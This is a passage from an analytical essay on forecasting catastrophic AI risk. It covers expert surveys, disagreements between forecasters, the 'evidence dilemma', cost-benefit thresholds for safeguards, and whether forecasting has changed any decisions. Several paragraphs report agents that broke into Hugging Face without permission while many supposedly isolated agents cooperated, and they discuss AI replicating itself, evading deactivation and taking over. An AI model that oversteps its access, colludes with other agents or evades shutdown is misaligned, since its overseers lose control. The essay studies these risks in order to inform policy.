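*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) asks whether the change up to 2023 reflects evidence or an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The habit fits the last two surveys but not the first two. It also doesn't easily explain why the date moved five years closer between 2023 and 2024, since a date always the same distance away should move later each year.

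The wording of the question affects the forecasts even more than the year of the survey. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about the automation of every occupation, the median date was 2098, 56 years after the median date for every task. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to see why automating the last occupations would take another half-century. The size of the gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view, although some might expect laws or customs to preserve certain jobs.

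The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was about 18%. A small change in answers can double the median because many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. When the survey pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median could have stayed below 10% if little more than one respondent in 100 had given a lower figure.

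Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading companies, who now publish less at these conferences. The respondents' median forecast for when AI would solve a major open maths problem was about 2054, which may have been almost three decades too late. That is some evidence about how well they judge the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about how well they judge what very capable AI would do.

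### Looking for the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up the XPT by bringing together the 22 worried and sceptical forecasters mentioned earlier. The worried group had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group at 0.1%. The organisers asked them to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds, so that at least part of their disagreement could be tested.

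Neither group moved much towards the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, participants' responses implied that resolving one of the best near-term questions would close only about 5% of the gap. The groups disagreed mainly about later decades. Someone can expect AI to improve quickly until 2030 and still believe that people will notice the dangers and control them, or expect slower progress and think control will eventually fail.

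A finding that AI could replicate itself and evade deactivation would, alone, do little to resolve the disagreement between sceptical and worried forecasters. It would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but only to 1%, which would remove less than one percentage point from a gap of nearly 25. The worried forecasters' estimate would probably rise too, so the gap could even grow.

If the sign didn't appear, the worried forecasters would have to lower their estimate, and how far depends on how strongly they had expected it. Suppose one of them gave it a 30% chance and would move to 32% if it appeared. Their estimate without it would have to be

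(25% − 0.3 × 32%) ÷ 0.7 = 22%.

The sceptic, who thinks the sign has only a 1% chance of appearing, therefore expects the worried person to end up at about 22%. The worried person expects the sceptic to rise to about 0.4%. But, as with the asteroid's impact probability, a consistent forecaster can't expect their own estimate to move up or down on average. Each side can therefore expect nearly all of the change to be in the other's estimate when the evidence arrives.

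The break-in at Hugging Face partly resembled the sign the sceptics described, since the agents attacked an outside company without permission. It falls well short of showing that AI can support itself and escape attempts to shut it down. A sceptic could reasonably treat it as a failure of ordinary security that OpenAI corrected, while a worried forecaster could point out that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had cooperated.

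More recent evidence has changed some people's estimates, but the disagreement continues. After METR's November report, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Forecasts about the next year can be checked soon. If AI hasn't taken over by the end of 2027, that will count strongly against anyone who thought it probable by then, but very little against someone who expects it in 2060.

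### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before forecasters agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while good evidence about its risks takes time to collect. A government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, and one that waits may act too late. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of its advisory panel. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises the question as how much evidence people should need before they act.

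The answer depends partly on the chance that clear evidence would come in time. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would completely prevent a disaster that costs $1,000 billion. A government can pay for it now, or wait and pay only if clear evidence of the danger appears. If p is the chance that the danger is real, and q is the chance that the evidence would then come in time, waiting costs on average

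p × (q × 10 + (1 − q) × 1,000) billion dollars.

Waiting is better when this is less than 10:

| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is better if the chance of timely evidence is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 91% |

People who disagree about the danger could still agree to wait if they were 95% sure of a timely warning. If they thought a timely warning was only 60% likely, someone who put the danger at 2% would wait and someone who put it at 5% would act. Extinction would be so much worse than the burden of most measures that even a small chance that the evidence would come too late could justify acting early. But some measures may not work, and a restriction that drives development to a less careful company could increase the risk.

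Nobody has measured q, but events in 2026 give reasons not to assume it's close to 100%. OpenAI worked out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own a week after they had finished, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold became public when the models in question had existed for almost four months. Neither delay led to a global catastrophe, but a more capable system might leave less time to correct mistakes.

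Companies can improve the chance of a timely warning by giving outside evaluators access while they are still developing a model. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the details private. A government that wants to check the warning before acting on it would need its own access to the evidence.

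## Whether better forecasts change priorities and decisions

A government with full access to the evidence about AI might make the same decision whatever the evidence showed. If no possible forecast would change its decision, the government has no reason to pay for a more accurate one.

### When accuracy matters

Suppose a safeguard costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss L. It is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe, p, satisfies

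p > C ÷ (r × L).

If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, L for extinction is $8 quadrillion (8 × 10¹⁵ dollars). A safeguard that removes 10% of the risk is then worth buying for $1 billion if the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 800,000. At $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of what the world produces in a year, it is worth buying if the chance is above 1.25%.

The table shows what the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts should do if they accept these assumptions. The percentages in the headings are their median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

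| Cost of removing a tenth of the risk | Probability needed | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.000125% | Buy | Buy |
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | Buy | Buy |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | Refuse | Buy |
| $100 trillion | 12.5% | Refuse | Refuse |

The two medians lead to different decisions only for measures that cost between $3 trillion and $24 trillion. The $1 billion safeguard would be worth buying even if both medians were a thousand times too high.

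The $10 trillion measure would produce a net gain of $14 trillion if the experts are right (benefits of $24 trillion) and a net loss of $7 trillion if the superforecasters are right (benefits of $3 trillion). A government that gives each group a 50% chance of being right should buy the measure, because its expected net gain is about $3.5 trillion. If it could find out which group was right before deciding, it would buy only if the experts were right, and its expected gain would be half of $14 trillion, or $7 trillion. Finding out is therefore worth about $3.5 trillion. The same information is worth nothing for the $1 billion safeguard, because it wouldn't change the decision.

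Real research gives less certain answers, which have no value if they are too weak to change the decision. If a study identifies the right group 60% of the time, then even if it favours the superforecasters, the government should still put the chance of extinction at about 1.4% and so buy the measure anyway. The study can change the decision only if it is right more than about two thirds of the time. At 80%, it is worth about $1.4 trillion. Evidence this strong may be hard to find soon, since answering one of the best near-term questions about AI would close only about 5% of the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters.

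The example also assumes that the government knows how well the safeguard works. Nobody has a $1 billion safeguard that is known to remove a tenth of the risk from AI. If $1 billion removed only one part in 100,000 of the risk, the probability needed to justify the spending would again be 1.25%, and the two groups would disagree about spending $1 billion as they do about spending $10 trillion. A better estimate of what a safeguard does can be as useful as a better estimate of the risk.

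The decision also depends on the value assigned to a life, which American regulators put above $10 million. At $10 million, the $10 trillion measure is worth buying if the chance is at least 0.125%, so both groups should buy it. Counting future generations, as Bostrom does, would make the required chance much lower.

The example leaves out less deadly catastrophes and any benefits lost because of the measure, such as medical discoveries that a slowdown in AI would delay. It gives a death in 2090 the same weight as one next year. It also assumes the government can buy every measure that passes the test, whereas a real government has to choose among them.

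### Three risks in different orders

Deciding which risks to prioritize requires comparing them. The table compares Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe over the next century, from *The Precipice*, with the XPT's medians for 2100.

| | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Domain experts, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% | 12% |
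| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% | 8% |

AI ranks first in every column except the superforecasters' estimates for catastrophe, where nuclear war ranks first. Ord and the superforecasters both thought natural pandemics were much less likely than engineered ones to end humanity. Ord put the chance for natural pandemics at 0.01%.

Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Almost all of this disagreement is about pathogens, where Ord's estimate is about 300 times the superforecasters'. Their estimates for nuclear war are nearly the same. Ord later explained that he hadn't rated nuclear war higher because there is no known scientific route from an all-out war with today's weapons to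 human extinction.

Some of that gap comes from the definitions. Ord includes permanent collapse of civilisation and permanent tyranny, and his forecast period ends about 20 years after the XPT's. These differences probably don't explain a factor of 300. Someone choosing between nuclear and pandemic work would learn more from research on engineered pathogens than from another estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

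The experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI and from nuclear war were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters', but both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Ord thought it was 100 times as likely. A funder dividing a fixed budget between these two risks therefore doesn't need to know which group was right, but does need to know whether Ord was.

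Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If his estimate for AI were three times too high and the one for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous as nuclear war. But if his estimate for AI were three times too high and the one for engineered pandemics three times too low, pandemics would be the greater danger. Ord also assumed in *The Precipice* that people will respond to these dangers, and he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high if they didn't.

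*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know existential risks to within a factor of three. It also points out that Ord never specifies whether his figure for "unaligned" AI covers only systems that pursue goals of their own, or also systems that make disastrous mistakes or obey a tyrant. A funder needs to know this because research on controlling an AI system does little to stop a tyrant who already controls one.

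Ord also gave a chance of about 1 in 30 to unforeseen dangers from human activity, about the same as he gave engineered pandemics. Nobody can build a specific safeguard against a danger they haven't foreseen, so if he is right, more of the money should go to work that helps with many dangers, such as improving how institutions make decisions.

### What the next dollar can do

How much a funder should spend on a risk also depends on how far spending could reduce the risk and how much others already spend on it.

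The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, used to provide about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. Ord writes that its withdrawal caused the field to collapse, and that experts had to leave for other careers. If each doubling of a field's budget removes the same share of the risk, the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the budget. With 55% of the money left, an extra dollar does about 1.8 times (1 ÷ 0.55) as much good as before, even if the chance of nuclear war hasn't changed.

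Ord thinks the chance has risen as well, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. If it had doubled, an extra dollar would be worth about 3.6 times as much. (The real effect might be smaller at first, since a funder may have to train new people to replace those who left.)

Under the same assumption, a funder should divide its budget between two fields in proportion to their risks if money is equally effective in both and nobody else is funding them. On Ord's estimates, a funder with $1 billion for AI and nuclear war would spend about $10 million on nuclear war. On either XPT group's estimates, it would spend about $160 million. A better forecast could therefore change this decision a lot, but so could better information about effectiveness. If doubling a field's budget removed 16 times as large a share of nuclear risk as of AI risk, the funder would spend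 about $140 million on nuclear war even on Ord's estimates.

People can misjudge how effective a measure will be as badly as they misjudge risk. Ord recalls that experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Anyone who had relied on the experts' view before 2020 would have undervalued spending on vaccines.

Some defences are worthwhile for other reasons. Ord favours filters and germicidal ultraviolet light in schools and offices, partly because they would also reduce ordinary colds and flu. If these everyday benefits are worth B, the test becomes

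p > (C − B) ÷ (r × L).

If a $100 billion programme saved $90 billion by reducing sick days, the extinction risk needed to justify it would be only a tenth as high. If it saved $100 billion or more, the government could approve it without estimating extinction risk.

Strong evidence of a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend money on reducing it. Biosecurity specialists expected governments to overspend after Covid and then lose interest. Ord found that the overspending never happened, and that budgets for future pandemics were disappointing in the United Kingdom and worse in the United States. Covid was far better evidence of the danger than any forecast, so inaccurate forecasts were probably not the main obstacle to spending.

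### Has forecasting changed any decisions?

In 2026 a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold urged donors to stop funding forecasting in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute, and thought the money had achieved little.

The post compares forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose supporters look for problems it might solve. Donors can point to hens that no longer live in cages, or to about 200,000 lives saved by malaria nets, but the author knew of no comparable results from forecasting. The author argues that if forecasts were useful, donors would be paying teams to answer important questions rather than to build more platforms. Forecasting is also fun, so people can easily believe they are doing good when they are mostly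 playing a game.

The institute's chief executive, who noted his conflict of interest, replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies, senior US national security officials, and research at US and UK government agencies. He couldn't publish most of the details because they were confidential, but the institute had shared some with its funders.

He could discuss one case openly. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for better AI benchmarks partly because of the XPT. The XPT's participants had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They had also shown that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle their disagreement about AI's effects.

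He admitted that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that the institute hadn't yet identified whom people should trust instead. He also said its forecasts of policies' effects often didn't fit the decisions officials faced, and that it had included too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon to properly compare their accuracy with everyone else's. He still had "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether the research would have enough impact.

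Comparing the institute with malaria nets is unfair in one respect. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people every year, so researchers can count the lives that nets save, but nobody can count the lives saved from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Requiring such a count would also rule out most work on nuclear war. The chief executive preferred to compare the institute with think tanks and with organisations that publish data for anyone to use, though he acknowledged that evaluations of those are usually poor too.

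But donors can reasonably ask for evidence that someone made a different decision. The benchmark case at least partly meets that standard. The result is modest because better benchmarks help people measure AI but don't make it safer by themselves.

The confidential cases may be more important, but outsiders can't tell whether a forecast changed a policy or supported one that officials had already chosen. Forecasts that influence policy can also do harm. One commenter thought the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were far too low, and worried that advice based on them had made companies' safety policies worse. Someone who found those estimates reasonable could see the same advice as a success.

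In the example of the $10 trillion measure, $100 million of forecasting would pay for itself if it had even a 1 in 35,000 chance of showing which XPT group was right. But nobody has proposed that measure, and there is no good way to check a figure like 1 in 35,000. When a commenter suggested that forecasts might influence organisations with enormous budgets, the post's author replied that people are very bad at estimating small percentages.

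A more modest argument is easier to check. The chief executive says governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy. If forecasts made $10 billion of that spending 1% more effective, the gain would equal the $100 million. Donors could look for an effect this size by studying particular grants or programmes.

The chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and to let officials use confidential documents when they ask a question. Cheaper forecasts would weaken the objection about cost, but officials would still have to ask questions whose answers could change what they do.

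### Congress asks for the probabilities

The US Congress required forecasts of this kind in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. According to the U.S. Code, the act made the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing catastrophic and existential risk. The secretary had to report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years. Each report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of how likely catastrophes are and how much harm they could do. It must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years.

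The Act also requires plans for meeting people's basic needs after a disaster, even if several kinds of critical infrastructure stop working for a long time. Officials can write those plans without agreeing on how likely such a disaster is.

The government asked a research centre run by RAND to help with the assessment. The centre's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND announced the work in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, ten months after the secretary's report was due.

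The researchers gave probabilities where they thought the evidence was good enough. Asteroids about 3 km across hit Earth roughly once in 10 million years, and the largest volcanic eruptions happen roughly once in 15,000 years. Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, the chance is about 0.0003% for such an impact and 0.2% for such an eruption.

The eruption is more than 600 times as likely as the asteroid impact, but that doesn't make preventing it a better use of money. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to stop an eruption, whereas people may be able to deflect an asteroid if they find it early enough. Money for volcanoes would have to go towards warnings, evacuations and food.

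They found published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", and concluded only that overall catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase.

They did not concentrate on probabilities because the evidence is thin for many of the risks and they expected to have little confidence in any estimates for the foreseeable future. They also thought the risks arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed.

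Instead they described how each disaster could unfold and where people could intervene. In their example, a solar storm knocks out electricity grids. People could harden the equipment, shut it down when a warning comes, stockpile spare transformers or store food. For risks with better evidence, such as small asteroids, they recommended ordinary emergency plans. For AI and engineered pandemics, they wanted governments to test their strategies against many possible futures, much as in robust decision making.

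This approach gives officials many options but little help in dividing a budget between them. People compare the risks anyway. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) concluded from the assessment that climate change is serious but not existential, and that concern about it shouldn't overshadow risks that are existential. His main evidence was the researchers' finding that no published study had suggested climate change could kill a quarter of humanity in a single event.

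Pielke reached that conclusion without needing a precise probability for climate change, so an assessment can influence priorities by ruling out a route to disaster. The Act, however, counts only human extinction as existential, while Ord would also include a permanent collapse of civilisation.

A ten-year reporting schedule suits volcanic risk much better than AI risk, which changes faster. The report's literature search dates from September 2023, over a year before publication, and the next report to Congress isn't due until 2033, so officials will need other sources for a current view of AI.

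There is little public evidence that the assessment changed spending or policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026), President Trump ordered a full-scale review of FEMA soon after the assessment, in January 2025, and the council in charge approved its final report only in May 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem* presents the Act as a blueprint for other countries, but argues that no government yet has a systematic programme for understanding these risks.

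### When a warning prevents the disaster

Even if a government acts on a forecast, it may not know later whether the forecast helped. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing computers that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how many of the repairs were necessary.

A forecast is self-defeating if people's response to it stops it from coming true. This can make an excellent forecaster look incompetent. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 100 dangers a 40% chance of causing a disaster if nobody acts, and another 100 dangers a 10% chance. Governments act on the 40% warnings and cut that risk by nine tenths, but ignore the others. About 4 dangers in the first group and 10 in the second then cause disasters, so the forecaster seems to have ranked the two groups the wrong way round.

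| Forecast if nobody acts | Response | Expected disasters in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Government acts | 4 |
| 10% | Government does nothing | 10 |

The warnings prevented about 36 disasters, but anyone who looked only at the results would think the forecaster had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. This record becomes more misleading as governments respond more sensibly to warnings.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon may attract investment that makes it arrive sooner. The forecaster would then look more perceptive than they were.

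For rare disasters, comparing results takes far too long. The biosecurity experts estimated that, with more capable AI, safeguards would cut the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. If they were right, the chance of going ten years with no such epidemic would be about 96% with the safeguards and 88% without them. Ten years with no epidemic would therefore be almost no evidence that the safeguards had worked, or that the forecasts behind them had been worth obtaining.

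Asteroids are an exception. Nobody can calculate what a prevented pandemic or war would have done, but if a spacecraft deflected an asteroid, astronomers could still calculate its original path and check whether the warning had been right.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving two probabilities in advance, one if the government acts and one if it doesn't. Then at least nobody will judge a warning about inaction by what happened after the government acted.

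Funders can test the value of forecasts more directly on ordinary decisions. In the discussion of the 2026 post, someone who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions but was working on one. A grantmaker could, for example, give its staff forecasts for a random half of similar grants and compare how many projects succeed in each half. If forecasts raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, the grantmaker would need about 390 grants in each group to detect the difference reliably. Few funders of work on existential risk make that many similar grants, and many of their projects have no measurable result within a few years.

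A smaller organisation could at least ask its staff to write down their plans before and after seeing a forecast. This costs almost nothing and shows how often forecasts change decisions. The organisation would still need measurable results to find out whether the new decisions are better.
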